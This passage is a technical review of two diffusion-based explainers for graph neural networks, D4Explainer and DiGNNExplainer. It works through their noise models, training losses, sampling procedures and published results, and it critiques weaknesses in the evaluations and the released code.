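$$Q_t=(1-\beta_t)\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}+\beta_t\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

The first matrix leaves the pair as it was, and the second swaps its two possible states, edge and no edge.

Training needs graphs at many noise levels, and simulating every step would be slow. Fortunately there is a shortcut. After $t$ steps, a pair differs from its original state only if it has flipped an odd number of times. Call the probability of this $\bar\beta_t$. The pair either differed already and didn't flip, or matched and did flip, so

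$$\bar\beta_t=\bar\beta_{t-1}(1-\beta_t)+(1-\bar\beta_{t-1})\beta_t$$

This rearranges to $1-2\bar\beta_t=(1-2\bar\beta_{t-1})(1-2\beta_t)$, and multiplying over all the steps gives

$$\bar\beta_t=\frac12-\frac12\prod_{i=1}^{t}(1-2\beta_i)$$

With 50 steps at $\beta=0.01$, the product is $0.98^{50}\approx0.364$, so $\bar\beta\approx0.32$. This is less than 0.5, the sum of the 50 probabilities, because a second flip undoes the first. As the number of steps grows, $\bar\beta$ approaches 0.5, and each pair of nodes becomes equally likely to be connected or not, regardless of the original graph.

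On sparse graphs this noise mostly adds edges, so denoising mostly means deleting them. An average molecule in Mutagenicity has 30 atoms, which form 435 pairs, and about 31 bonds. At $\bar\beta=0.32$, about 21 of those bonds remain, along with nearly 130 false ones. At $\bar\beta=0.5$, the graph has about 217 edges in total.

### The denoiser

The denoiser receives the noisy adjacency matrix, the node features of the original graph and the noise level. For every pair of nodes, it outputs the probability that an edge joined them in the clean graph. Some diffusion models predict only the previous, slightly less noisy graph. Chen and colleagues train theirs to predict the clean graph directly, because the intermediate graphs are random and make an unstable target.

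The denoiser is a provably powerful graph network (PPGN), which keeps a vector for each pair of nodes, whereas a GCN keeps one for each node. In every layer, two small networks turn each pair's vector into new vectors $u$ and $v$. For the pair $(i,j)$, the layer then computes $\sum_k u_{ik}v_{kj}$ over all nodes $k$, separately for each entry of the vectors. The pair's new vector therefore reflects whether $i$ and $j$ have neighbours in common, which lets the denoiser detect triangles. Pairs with no edge in the noisy graph also have vectors, so the denoiser can predict edges between them.

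D4Explainer draws each edge of the clean graph independently from the denoiser's probabilities. GNNInterpreter also treats edges as independent, which causes trouble when an atom has one free bond and two possible partners. D4Explainer's repeated rounds help because, once a draw contains one of the bonds, a little new noise will usually leave it in place, and the denoiser can then lower the probability of the other.

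### The loss weight

The denoiser learns by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}_{dist}=-\sum_{t=1}^{T}w_t\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log p_\theta(G_0\mid G_t)\right],\qquad w_t=1+\frac1T-2\bar\beta_t$$

Here $G_0$ is a training graph, $G_t$ is its noisy version, and $p_\theta(G_0\mid G_t)$ is the probability that the denoiser assigns to $G_0$. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the training graphs and the random noise. The logarithm splits into one term per pair of nodes. Before weighting, a real bond that the denoiser rates at 0.9 adds 0.11 to the loss, and one rated at 0.1 adds 2.30.

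The weight $w_t$ sets how much each noise level counts. The printed formula gives less weight to noisier graphs, although according to the paper $w_t$ "prioritizes more challenging denoising tasks at larger timesteps". With $T=50$, the weight falls from 1.02 for a graph without noise to 0.38 at $\bar\beta=0.32$ and 0.02 at $\bar\beta=0.5$, which is pure noise. Nearly clean graphs, the easiest to repair, therefore count about 50 times as much as pure noise.

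The code that Chen and colleagues released contains the same expression, so this isn't just a misprint. However, the code also appears to attach the weights to the wrong graphs. It stacks the batch by noise level, with all the graphs at the first level, then all those at the second, but it lists the weights in a repeating cycle through the levels. With 32 graphs and ten levels, a graph's weight is almost unrelated to its own noise level, so all levels would count about equally.

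There is a case for the printed weights, because at $\bar\beta=0.5$ the noisy edges carry no information about the original, and the denoiser can learn little more than how often nodes with given features are joined. But sampling starts from this kind of graph. The released code makes the mismatch between training and sampling worse. The paper draws $\bar\beta$ uniformly between 0 and 0.5 during training, while the code's default stops at 0.4, so the denoiser never trains on pure noise.

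The code also counts an error on a real edge 2.5 times as heavily as one on a missing edge, which the paper doesn't mention. This inflates the denoiser's probabilities. A pair of atoms with a true 7% chance of a bond, the average for Mutagenicity, would get about 16%. It's unclear whether this version of the code produced the published figures. Its classifier for Mutagenicity is a GCN, for example, while the paper reports a different architecture.

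### What the classifier contributes to training

D4Explainer also has a counterfactual mode, which starts from a real graph and looks for small changes that alter its label. In that mode the classifier helps to train the denoiser, through a second loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{cf}=-\mathbb{E}\log\left(1-f(\tilde G_0)[\hat Y_{G_0}]\right)$$

Here $\tilde G_0$ is the repaired graph and $\hat Y_{G_0}$ is the label the classifier gave the original. The loss is large when the repaired graph keeps the original's label. The total loss is $\mathcal{L}_{dist}+\alpha\mathcal{L}_{cf}$, with $\alpha$ between 0.001 and 0.1 depending on the dataset.

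For model-level explanation, Chen and colleagues drop $\mathcal{L}_{cf}$, since it rewards changing the label. The denoiser then learns from the training graphs of all classes together, without using the classifier. One denoiser can therefore be used for every target class, and even for a different classifier trained on the same data. In the released code, however, the model-level function loads whatever denoiser the main script has trained, and that script includes $\mathcal{L}_{cf}$ unless the user sets its weight to zero.

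### Guided sampling

To explain a class, the user chooses a number of nodes $N$, a number of candidates $K$ and a number of rounds $T$. The search then runs as follows:

1. Draw a random graph in which each pair of nodes has an edge with probability 0.5.
2. Run the denoiser and draw $K$ clean candidates from its edge probabilities.
3. Score every candidate with the classifier and keep the one with the highest target-class probability.
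4. Add noise to this graph, slightly less than in the previous round.
5. Repeat from step 2 until $T$ rounds are complete. The final noise level is zero, so the last graph kept is the explanation.

In Chen and colleagues' example run for the "house" class of BA-3Motif, the graph kept in the first round scored 0.35, which was the best of its round but close to a random guess among three classes. The kept graph's score rose to 0.47, 0.73 and 0.87 at the quarter marks and 0.99 at the end. A poor early choice does little harm because the heavy noise that follows erases most of it. Later rounds can also add or remove any edge, whereas XGNN's actions only add edges.

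### Selection compared with conditional sampling

The paper derives the search from a formula for conditional sampling, which means drawing graphs from the dataset's distribution given that they belong to class $C$:

$$q_C(G_{t-1}\mid G_t)\propto p_\theta(\tilde G_0\mid G_t)\,q(G_{t-1}\mid\tilde G_0)\,f(C\mid\tilde G_0)$$

This rule selects a clean graph with probability proportional to its probability under the denoiser times its classifier score. Chen and colleagues point out that computing this selection probability exactly would require scoring every possible clean graph, so they take the best of $K$ candidates instead.

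The two procedures can behave very differently. The paper's overview diagram shows eight candidates with scores of 0.17, 0.87, 0.34, 0.46, 0.27, 0.93, 0.55 and 0.62. D4Explainer always keeps the one at 0.93, whereas choosing in proportion to the scores would select it only 22% of the time and the one at 0.87 almost as often, at 21%. Proportional choice needs no extra scoring and approaches the exact rule as $K$ grows, so conditional sampling is more feasible than the paper suggests. It would give more varied explanations, which matters for a class with several patterns, but it would steer the search only weakly, since even the candidate at 0.17 would be chosen 4% of the time.

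Because the method keeps the highest-scoring of $K$ candidates, $K$ controls the trade-off between realism and score. At $K=1$ the classifier has no influence, so the result is an ordinary sample from the dataset's distribution and gives no information about the class. Independent edge draws give every graph some chance of appearing, so an enormous $K$ would find the highest-scoring graph of all, and the search would again produce the nonsense graphs that the denoiser is meant to prevent.

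At $K=20$ the protection is real but limited. The chance that a round keeps a given kind of graph is at most 20 times the chance of drawing it once. If the denoiser produces some odd structure once in a million draws, that structure will be kept in at most one round in 50,000. This bound covers only a single round. Each selection changes the denoiser's later inputs, so small biases can build up over 50 or 100 rounds.

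A finished explanation may reflect the dataset as well as the classifier. If the denoiser has learned that houses are common in the data, houses will appear among the candidates whether or not the classifier uses them. One could test for this with the released training scripts, which can fit a classifier to randomly shuffled labels as a sanity check. Clear motifs in the explanations of such a classifier would have to come from the dataset. The paper reports no model-level results from such a test.

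### Where the node types come from

D4Explainer adds noise only to edges, and its denoiser needs the node features of the original graph. A search that starts from a random graph has no original graph to supply them. The paper's algorithm takes the number of nodes as input but doesn't specify their features, so it is unclear which atoms an explanation of a molecular class contains.

The code partly resolves this. Its function for one model-level step takes a random adjacency matrix and an input described in a comment as "node features of the dataset", so the user must supply the atoms and D4Explainer only arranges the bonds between them. Neither the paper nor this function specifies how to choose the atoms. The function also returns a single graph, keeping every edge with a probability above 0.5, and the explainer's code has no loop that draws and scores $K$ candidates. Anyone repeating the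 experiments would have to write that loop and choose the atoms.

This restricts what an explanation can reveal. The search can form a nitro group only if the supplied atoms include a nitrogen and two oxygens. XGNN and GNNInterpreter choose node types during the search, so they can show that a classifier responds to oxygen, whereas D4Explainer needs that information in its input. Chen and colleagues leave node and edge attributes to future work, and DiGNNExplainer later took up node features.

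### Results against XGNN

Chen's group generated 100 explanation graphs per setting and averaged their target-class probabilities. "Mutag" here means the Mutagenicity dataset of 4,337 molecules. Tree-Cycle and Tree-Grid are node-classification tasks, in which the classifier decides whether a node belongs to the tree or to an attached cycle or grid. The edge counts are not in the paper but are calculated from its density figures, assuming, as explained below, that each edge is counted twice in the density.

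| Dataset | Nodes | D4Explainer, probability | XGNN, probability | D4Explainer, edges | XGNN, edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutag | 6 | 0.832 | 0.523 | 5.0 | 9.7 |
| Mutag | 7 | 0.856 | 0.824 | 8.0 | 11.7 |
| Mutag | 8 | 0.920 | 0.875 | 10.1 | 14.0 |
| BA-3Motif | 5 | 0.997 | 0.632 | 3.9 | 6.9 |
| BA-3Motif | 6 | 1.000 | 0.883 | 5.9 | 8.0 |
| BA-3Motif | 7 | 0.998 | 0.834 | 7.2 | 10.6 |
| Tree-Grid | 9 | 0.994 | 0.836 | 15.1 | 16.4 |
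| Tree-Grid | 10 | 0.991 | 0.902 | 19.0 | 22.0 |
| Tree-Cycle | 5 | 0.991 | 0.968 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Tree-Cycle | 6 | 0.995 | 0.989 | 6.9 | 7.0 |
| Tree-Cycle | 7 | 0.989 | 0.992 | 8.4 | 9.0 |

D4Explainer leads on BA-3Motif and Tree-Grid, and the two methods are nearly level on Tree-Cycle. On Mutag, the large gap at six atoms almost closes at seven. The paper gives no standard deviations and doesn't specify which class each average refers to. Not knowing the class matters most for Mutag, because if its classifier has a default class, as the one for the smaller MUTAG set seems to, high scores for that class would be easy to get.

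XGNN's 0.523 on Mutag is close to chance, and its edge count suggests that the search went wrong. In a normal nitro group, each oxygen's only neighbour is the nitrogen. A six-atom graph with such a group can have at most eight bonds, two to the oxygens and six among the other four atoms. XGNN's graphs averaged 9.7, so many of them could not have contained the group. The paper doesn't describe XGNN's settings, including whether its valency rule was active. D4Explainer may also have had an advantage because it was given its atoms, while XGNN had to choose its own.

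### Too few edges for a house

The paper defines density as the number of edges divided by the square of the number of nodes, without specifying whether an edge between $i$ and $j$ counts once or twice. XGNN's figures imply that it counts twice. Its density for five nodes on BA-3Motif is 0.552, which is 13.8 edges by the formula, but five nodes form only ten pairs, so the density could not exceed 0.4 if each edge counted once. Graph libraries usually store an undirected edge in both directions, and counting both would give a plausible 6.9 edges.

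D4Explainer's own figures fit the same convention. It reports a density of 0.400 for five-node graphs on Tree-Cycle. If each edge were counted once, all 100 graphs would have every possible edge. Counting each edge twice gives an average of five edges, the number in a five-node ring.

On BA-3Motif at five nodes, D4Explainer's density is 0.313, or an average of about 3.9 edges. A house has six edges and a five-node cycle has five. A connected graph on five nodes needs at least four, so some of the 100 graphs must be disconnected. Every graph in BA-3Motif has its motif attached to a base graph, so a disconnected graph is not in-distribution. Yet the 100 graphs have an average target-class probability of 0.997. The paper lists low density as an advantage and calls the explanations "sparse and succinct", but a graph can also be sparse because its motif is missing.

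The node features may explain the high scores. In the code released by Chen and colleagues, each BA-3Motif node has four numbers that combine a label for the node's role in its graph with random noise. The noise adds up to 0.75 to each number, and the role's position gets an extra 0.25. About a third of nodes therefore have a value above 0.75, which identifies their role. If the motifs differ in their roles, a classifier could recognise the class with hardly any edges. Scoring the same nodes without edges would show how much the features contribute.

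The released BA-3Motif classifier also applies dropout, a training technique that sets a random part of a network's values to zero, even when it scores finished graphs. The same graph therefore gets a different probability each time, so the best of 20 candidates is chosen partly by chance.

The shortage of edges could come from the denoiser's training graphs, which have about 22 nodes and edges between roughly 13% of the pairs. In a five-node house, edges join 60% of the pairs. A denoiser trained only on large, sparse graphs may well remove too many edges from a small one. Mutag has a similar size mismatch, with molecules averaging 30 atoms and explanations of six to eight. There, however, the larger explanations have too many edges. At eight atoms, they average 2.5 neighbours per atom, against 2.0 in the real molecules.

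### The effect of candidates and rounds

Chen and colleagues tried five combinations of $K$ and $T$. The table lists them by the total number of candidates scored, which is $K\times T$.

| K | T | Candidates | BA-3Motif, 5 nodes | Mutag, 6 nodes | Tree-Grid, 9 nodes | Tree-Cycle, 6 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 200 | 0.798 | 0.524 | 0.897 | 0.991 |
| 10 | 50 | 500 | 0.899 | 0.799 | 0.901 | 0.987 |
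| 20 | 50 | 1,000 | 0.967 | 0.812 | 0.994 | 0.994 |
| 30 | 50 | 1,500 | 0.972 | 0.823 | 0.994 | 0.997 |
| 20 | 100 | 2,000 | 0.997 | 0.832 | 0.972 | 0.992 |

On Mutag, the number of rounds matters far more than the number of candidates per round, $K$. Going from 10 rounds to 50 raises the score by 0.29, while raising $K$ from 10 to 30 adds 0.02. If all the runs used similar atoms, the lower score at 10 rounds also shows that the supplied atoms can't account for the whole score. On Tree-Cycle, every setting works. The paper recommends at least 20 candidates and 50 rounds.

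The headline scores of 0.997 and 0.832 match the last row, which is the best of the five settings for those two datasets. For Tree-Grid, the score in the main comparison matches the run with 20 candidates and 50 rounds, which is also a top score. D4Explainer's published figures therefore reflect some tuning on the target-class probability itself, and the paper doesn't report similar tuning for XGNN.

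For BA-3Motif and Mutag, the score rises steadily with the total number of candidates. Scoring more graphs and keeping good ones would improve the result of almost any search, so showing what the denoising adds requires a control, such as the best of 2,000 random graphs on the same nodes. With five nodes, the true maximum can be found by scoring every graph, because ten node pairs allow only $2^{10}=1{,}024$ graphs on a fixed set of nodes, fewer than the number of candidates scored in the last setting. Six nodes allow 32,768, still few enough to score them all. Comparing the true maximum with D4Explainer's result would also show how much keeping the graphs realistic lowers the score.

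### Distances from the real graphs

The paper's evidence that its explanations are in-distribution is a set of measurements called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares two collections of graphs. It first reduces each graph to a histogram, for example of how many neighbours its nodes have. A kernel $k$ then gives any two histograms a similarity between 0 and 1. For explanations $x$ and real test graphs $y$,

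$$\text{MMD}^2=\mathbb{E}[k(x,x')]+\mathbb{E}[k(y,y')]-2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,y)]$$

The first two terms measure how similar the graphs are within each collection, and the last measures how similar they are between the collections. If the collections have the same distribution, the result is zero.

The kernel is $k=e^{-d^2/2\sigma^2}$, where $d$ is the earth mover's distance, the least work needed to turn one histogram into the other. Suppose that every node in the explanations has two neighbours, while in each real graph half the nodes have two and half have three. Half of the histogram's mass must then move one place, so $d=0.5$. With $\sigma=1$, the similarity is 0.88 and the squared MMD is $1+1-2\times0.88$, or about 0.24.

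Chen and colleagues computed the MMD for the number of neighbours each node has, clustering (how often a node's neighbours are joined to each other) and the spectrum (the eigenvalues of a matrix that describes the graph). D4Explainer had the lowest total of ten methods on BA-3Motif, at 0.181 against 0.257 for the runner-up. Its total was also the lowest on the molecule datasets BBBP and NCI1, and second-lowest on Mutag, also a molecule dataset, at 0.142 against 0.138 for the best method.

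All of these distances concern counterfactual explanations, which start from a real graph and change a limited share of its edges, so they begin close to the data. Model-level explanations start from noise and have five to ten nodes. The paper reports no MMD for them, so the claim that they are in-distribution relies on how the denoiser was trained, and the fragmented graphs on BA-3Motif are evidence against that claim. A direct test would generate explanations as large as the real graphs and compare them with real graphs of the same class. This test would still miss chemical errors, because the three statistics ignore atom types.

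Chen and colleagues note that users can add constraints to the selection step, for instance on size or sparsity. This step could also discard candidates that break a chemical valency rule before comparing scores, much as XGNN undoes forbidden steps. The published experiments used no such constraints.

### Choosing the size

The paper names the number of nodes as a limitation, since a good explanation depends on it and choosing it well may require domain knowledge. On Tree-Grid, for example, D4Explainer scored 0.832 with eight nodes and 0.994 with nine, the size of the dataset's three-by-three grid motif. Someone who didn't know the motif would have had no reason to pick nine in advance.

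Chen and colleagues suggest trying several sizes and keeping the one with the highest target-class probability. On Mutag the score was still rising at eight atoms, the largest size tested, so this rule gives no stopping point there. It also relies on target-class probability, which was high even for the nonsense graphs. A user could instead look for the smallest size at which the score levels off, which would have found the grid.

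The paper also lists as limitations the resources needed to train on large graphs and the possibility that an explanation may not carry over to a classifier with a different architecture. The second is hardly a fault, because two classifiers trained on the same molecules can rely on different features, and a faithful method should then return different graphs for them. D4Explainer is well suited to comparing two such classifiers because a single denoiser can serve both. With the same atoms and the same random starting graphs, any consistent difference between the explanations would have to come from the classifiers.

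## DiGNNExplainer: diffusion with node features and several node types

D4Explainer generates the edges between nodes, but the user must supply the node features. This is a serious limitation when the class depends mainly on the features, as it often does in graphs of authors, papers and conferences. *Discrete Diffusion-Based Model-Level Explanation of Heterogeneous GNNs with Node Features*, by Pallabee Das and Stefan Heindorf, presents DiGNNExplainer, which uses additional diffusion models to generate the features too. It builds a pool of finished graphs and returns the one with the highest classifier score.

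### Authors, papers and keywords

A heterogeneous graph has more than one type of node or edge. *Heterogeneous Graph Attention Network* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of the film database IMDB, where movies have edges to their actors and directors. Another example is the bibliography DBLP, which in the version from *MAGNN* (2020) is a single graph of 4,057 authors, 14,328 papers, 7,723 terms and 20 conferences. The classifier labels each author node with one of four research areas: databases, data mining, artificial intelligence or information retrieval. An explanation graph therefore shows an author and some surrounding nodes.

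Each author has a bag-of-words vector, which records which words appear in the keywords of the author's papers and ignores their order. With a vocabulary of "query", "index", "ranking" and "proof", an author whose keywords include only the first two would have the vector (1, 1, 0, 0). If this author has one paper at one conference, the graph around them has the same structure as the graph around an information retrieval researcher who also has one paper at one conference. Only the features, such as a 1 for "ranking", distinguish the two authors.

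According to Wang and colleagues, the authors' labels in DBLP come from the conferences they submitted to. The conference nodes have no features, however, so an explanation graph can show that a paper appeared at a conference but not which one. Most of the evidence for a research area therefore has to come from the words.

### Generating the structure

DiGNNExplainer first cuts small graphs to learn from out of the large graph, using forest fire sampling. The sampling starts at a random author node and "burns" outwards with a burning probability of 0.4. It stops once exactly $n$ nodes have burned, and starts again if the fire dies out earlier. Das and Heindorf used 200 of these subgraphs, 128 of them to train the structure generator.

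DiGNNExplainer generates graphs with DiGress, a discrete diffusion model by Vignac, Krawczuk and colleagues (2022). DiGress's noise changes node types as well as adding and removing edges. It preserves the overall frequencies of node types and edges, so a noisy graph stays about as sparse as a real one, whereas D4Explainer's noise eventually joins half of all pairs of nodes. Das and Heindorf train a separate model for each of six graph sizes, usually 10 to 15 nodes, because a single model for all sizes produced more disconnected graphs.

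### Generating the words

A second set of diffusion models generates the node features. DBLP needs six: four for authors (one per research area), one for papers and one for terms. Terms have continuous features, so their model adds ordinary numerical noise. For the bag-of-words vectors, Das and Heindorf built a discrete generator called DiTabDDPM, which uses the same type of noise as DiGress.

At each noise level, an entry keeps its original value with probability $\bar\alpha$. Otherwise, the method draws a new value according to how common each value is in the data. For example, if 5% of authors use a word and $\bar\alpha=0.4$, an author who has the word still has it with probability 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.43, and an author without it gains it with probability 0.03. If the method instead flipped entries the way D4Explainer flips edges, every author would eventually have about half of the 334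 words in the author vocabulary.

The denoiser receives the whole noisy vector and outputs a probability for each possible value of each entry. Its loss is the average cross-entropy over the $d$ entries:

$$L=\frac1d\sum_{i=1}^{d}\text{CrossEntropy}\left(p^{(i)},x^{(i)}\right)$$

Here $x^{(i)}$ is the true value and $p^{(i)}$ is the predicted distribution. Because the denoiser processes all the entries at once, it can learn that "query" and "index" tend to occur together.

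The structure and the word vectors are generated separately and combined only at the end, when each node receives a vector suited to its type. A node's words therefore don't depend on its neighbours, which Das and Heindorf acknowledge as a disadvantage. I think the disadvantage is bigger than they suggest, because in DBLP an author's words come from the author's own papers. Where the two vocabularies overlap, a paper's words should appear in its author's vector. Vectors generated independently can break this rule, and no later step checks for it.

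### Where the classifier comes in

DiGNNExplainer generates 256 graphs of each size, or 1,536 in total, and checks them against the dataset's metagraph, which records which node types may share an edge. For example, a DBLP graph fails if it joins an author directly to a conference. Only 231 graphs passed for DBLP and 188 for IMDB.

The classifier then scores every author in every remaining graph. For class $i$, the explanation is

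$$G_i=\arg\max_{G}\;\max_{v\in G}\,f(G,v)_i$$

where $v$ runs over the nodes of the type to be classified. For a dataset like MUTAG, where whole graphs have labels, the inner maximum disappears.

DiGNNExplainer uses the classifier only in this step, to select a candidate once, whereas D4Explainer selects one in every round. Its results are therefore less likely to move away from the data to suit the classifier. However, the search can't move towards a pattern that would score highly with the classifier if that pattern isn't in the pool. On IMDB the pool may contain very few distinct structures, since only 2.6% were distinct in a test with seven-node graphs.

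The dataset's labels also shape the pool before the classifier is involved. Each research area has its own word generator, so the pool already contains authors with typical database vocabularies. Any accurate classifier should label some of them "databases" with high confidence, whichever words it relies on.

The paper doesn't include a simple baseline that would show what the generation adds. The classifier could score the forest fire samples directly, and the best one for each class would be the explanation. It would be perfectly realistic because the samples are real graphs with real words. Drawing them took eight seconds for DBLP.

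### Realism of the structure

Das and Heindorf compared the explanation graphs with real graphs using MMD, the distance that Chen and colleagues had used for D4Explainer's counterfactuals. They added a comparison of node types. Lower scores are better in every comparison. One baseline was a variational autoencoder (VAE), a network that learns to compress graphs into vectors and generates new graphs from random vectors.

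| Dataset | Compared property | DiGNNExplainer | GNNInterpreter | D4Explainer | VAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DBLP | Node types | 0.023 | 0.708 | 0.708 | 0.121 |
| DBLP | Number of neighbours | 0.096 | 0.946 | 0.493 | 0.136 |
| DBLP | Spectrum | 0.556 | 0.077 | 0.111 | 0.570 |
| IMDB | Node types | 0.011 | 1.065 | 1.065 | 0.357 |
| IMDB | Number of neighbours | 0.062 | 0.730 | 0.356 | 0.205 |
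| IMDB | Spectrum | 0.288 | 0.058 | 0.051 | 0.590 |
| MUTAG | Number of neighbours | 0.213 | 0.240 | 0.603 | 0.683 |
| MUTAG | Clustering | 0.000 | 1.002 | 0.033 | 1.031 |
| MUTAG | Spectrum | 1.042 | 0.071 | 0.587 | 0.062 |

DiGNNExplainer does best on the number of neighbours in six of the seven datasets, all but BA-Shapes, which attaches houses to a random base graph. At least one baseline beats it on the spectrum in every dataset, often by a wide margin. The paper nevertheless concludes that DiGNNExplainer preserves the graph distributions "for all datasets" and doesn't discuss the spectrum.

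The node-type scores are less informative than they look, because the team converted DBLP and IMDB to graphs with a single node type before running the baselines. GNNInterpreter and D4Explainer received identical scores, as one would expect after that conversion. DiGNNExplainer also scored a perfect 0.0 for clustering on both datasets, but graphs that pass the metagraph check cannot contain triangles, because every permitted edge has exactly one paper end in DBLP and exactly one movie end in IMDB.

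The clustering result on MUTAG is more meaningful, since nothing in the method forbids triangles there. However, the paper treats every atom in MUTAG as the same type of node. If the classifier did too, the explanations couldn't identify nitro groups.

### Fidelity scores

The paper measures faithfulness in two ways. Predictive faithfulness is the target-class probability averaged over the classes. Ground-truth faithfulness, called motif coverage here, is the share of a class's motifs that appear in its explanation graph. For the real datasets, the motifs are communities, tightly linked groups of nodes that an algorithm finds in the sampled graphs. The table compares DiGNNExplainer with XGNN. "Equal split" is the probability each class would get if the classifier divided probability evenly among the classes.

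| Dataset | Equal split | XGNN, probability | DiGNNExplainer, probability | XGNN, coverage | DiGNNExplainer, coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DBLP | 0.250 | 0.243 | 0.895 | 0.549 | 0.882 |
| IMDB | 0.333 | 0.268 | 0.947 | 0.627 | 0.913 |
| MUTAG | 0.500 | 0.952 | 1.000 | 0.367 | 0.425 |
| BA-Shapes | 0.250 | 0.275 | 0.315 | 0.292 | 0.766 |
| Tree-Cycle | 0.500 | 0.566 | 0.525 | 0.288 | 0.716 |
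| Tree-Grid | 0.500 | 0.521 | 0.507 | 0.608 | 0.893 |
| BA-3Motif | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.432 | 0.296 | 0.639 |

DiGNNExplainer leads on the three real datasets. On each of the four synthetic ones, at least one baseline reached a higher probability.

The synthetic scores point to a problem with the classifiers. For any one node, the class probabilities add up to 1, and DiGNNExplainer picks the best node for each class separately, so its average can't fall below an equal split, which is 0.5 for two classes. An average of 0.507 therefore means that the highest and lowest probabilities for a class differ by only 0.014 across the whole pool, which for Tree-Grid contained 1,196 graphs. There is little to explain in a classifier whose output varies so little. Das and Heindorf attribute the low scores to a GCN that recognises nodes of the base graph much better than nodes of the motifs. Chen and colleagues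 reported probabilities above 0.99 on Tree-Grid with their own classifier.

On DBLP and IMDB, the methods explained different classifiers. DiGNNExplainer explained networks designed for richer data: GraphSAGE for DBLP, and HAN (the attention network by Wang and colleagues) for IMDB. The baselines explained GCNs trained without the original node features, although GNNInterpreter can optimise continuous features and could have used them.

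When Das and Heindorf ran DiGNNExplainer on GCNs, its average probability was 0.641 on DBLP and 0.410 on IMDB. These figures are more comparable with XGNN's 0.243 and 0.268. DiGNNExplainer still scores higher, but by a much smaller margin, and its IMDB figure is only modestly above an equal split among the classes.

Motif coverage hardly changed with the classifier, at 0.800 on DBLP and 0.850 on IMDB. A measure of fidelity should change more when the explanations fit the classifier so much worse. Coverage probably changed so little because the motifs come from the data, which DiGress learns to reproduce regardless of the classifier.

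The paper cites the benchmark *OpenXAI* (Agarwal, Ley and colleagues, 2022) for its two measures. Agarwal, Ley and colleagues warn against this kind of test there, because an accurate model may rely on features that are merely correlated with those that determine the labels. To prevent this, they made the features in the benchmark's synthetic data independent, but the features in DBLP may not be.

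Coverage is also a weak measure of what separates the classes. In a version of the test with 30 motifs shared by all classes, 26 of the IMDB motifs appeared in the best explanation of every class. The appendix on running time also describes the selection step as computing ground-truth faithfulness "to select the best explanation graph". If the experiments used that rule, DiGNNExplainer was partly optimising the measure on which it beat the baselines.

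### Do realistic words help?

To measure how realistic the words were, Das and Heindorf averaged the cosine similarity between every generated vector and every real one. They compared their discrete generator with a continuous one based on *TabDDPM* (2022), a diffusion model for tables, whose output they rounded to permitted values. *TabDDPM* uses discrete noise for categorical and binary features, although Das and Heindorf call it a continuous method. The experiment therefore compares discrete noise with rounded continuous noise, rather than with TabDDPM as designed.

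The team repeated the comparison with different numbers of words per author or movie. The probabilities are averages over ten runs.

| Dataset | Words | Similarity, discrete | Similarity, continuous | Probability, discrete | Probability, continuous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DBLP | 50 | 0.229 | 0.196 | 0.999 | 0.993 |
| DBLP | 8 | 0.353 | 0.221 | 0.835 | 0.995 |
| DBLP | 4 | 0.386 | 0.232 | 0.818 | 0.965 |
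| DBLP | 2 | 0.397 | 0.235 | 0.975 | 0.979 |
| IMDB | 3,066 (all) | 0.029 | 0.048 | 0.955 | 0.912 |
| IMDB | 10 | 0.083 | 0.016 | 0.924 | 0.954 |
| IMDB | 5 | 0.069 | 0.011 | 0.954 | 0.988 |
| IMDB | 2 | 0.040 | 0.005 | 0.976 | 0.974 |

The discrete generator produces words closer to the real ones in seven of the eight rows. The exception is IMDB with its full vocabulary, which is the hardest case and the closest to real use.

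Greater word similarity did not lead to higher target-class probabilities. In six of the eight rows, the generator with the more realistic words got the lower probability. But many of the gaps are small, and standard deviations in a similar experiment often exceeded 0.05, so the results don't show that realism lowers the probability either. In the most extreme case, the VAE's IMDB explanations reached a probability of 0.999 with a word similarity of 0.0, meaning that its movies shared practically no words with real ones. The probability may be high because the VAE produced realistic continuous features for the actors and directors, as Das and Heindorf suggest, or because the classifier was scoring graphs unlike any it was trained on.

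The paper acknowledges that the features of faithful explanations "are not always the most realistic". A high probability is weak evidence of fidelity, so a realistic explanation with a lower probability could be more faithful. Checking this would require a controlled test like Wang and Shen's near-misses. For example, one could take a real author, replace the words that the explanation singles out with other words of similar frequency, and count how often the label changes. The paper reports no such test.

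Average cosine similarity is a doubtful measure of realism because, like GNNInterpreter's average embedding, it favours hybrids. If half of the real authors have the vector (1, 0) and half have (0, 1), a generator that reproduces this mixture perfectly scores 0.5, while one that gives every author the vector (1, 1) scores 0.71. *Heterogeneous Graph Generation* (2024), which presents another generator tested on DBLP and IMDB, instead uses the earth mover's distance between features. If applied to whole vectors, that distance would be zero for the perfect mixture and positive for the hybrid.

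Das and Heindorf also built a version whose words depend on the graph structure. On DBLP with 50 words, its motif coverage was 0.905, compared with 0.882 for the main version, and its average probability was 1.0. They left it out of the main results because its cosine similarity was lower, at 0.219 compared with 0.229. A difference of 0.01 seems a poor reason to prefer words generated independently of an author's papers.

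### Reading the result

In the DBLP case study, the explanation graphs had 12 to 15 nodes, and the chosen author in each had a probability of 1.0. The graph for one class contained nine papers, and the others contained four to six. The paper charts how many of the author's word entries are 0 and how many are 1 but doesn't name the words, so readers can't tell which words mark a database researcher, although generating those words was the main advance over D4Explainer. Listing the words marked 1 for each author would make the explanation far more useful, provided the dataset's vocabulary is available.

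### Cost

The times below are in seconds and cover every graph size. The experiments ran on a desktop graphics card with 8 GB of memory.

| Dataset | XGNN | GNNInterpreter | D4Explainer | DiGNNExplainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DBLP | 1,102 | 79 | 39,175 | 5,895 |
| IMDB | 363 | 102 | 19,406 | 5,007 |
| MUTAG | 27 | 5 | 658 | 6,910 |
| Tree-Cycle | 119 | 73 | 659 | 5,192 |

DiGNNExplainer took between 33 minutes and about two hours on each of the seven datasets. Its running time barely depends on the size of the original graph because it trains only on small samples, so it was faster than D4Explainer on the two large graphs and much slower on most of the small datasets. On DBLP, training the structure generators took 88 of the 98 minutes, and training the word generators took about four. All of these generators could be used again to explain a second classifier trained on the same data,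 and scoring the pool again would take well under a minute.

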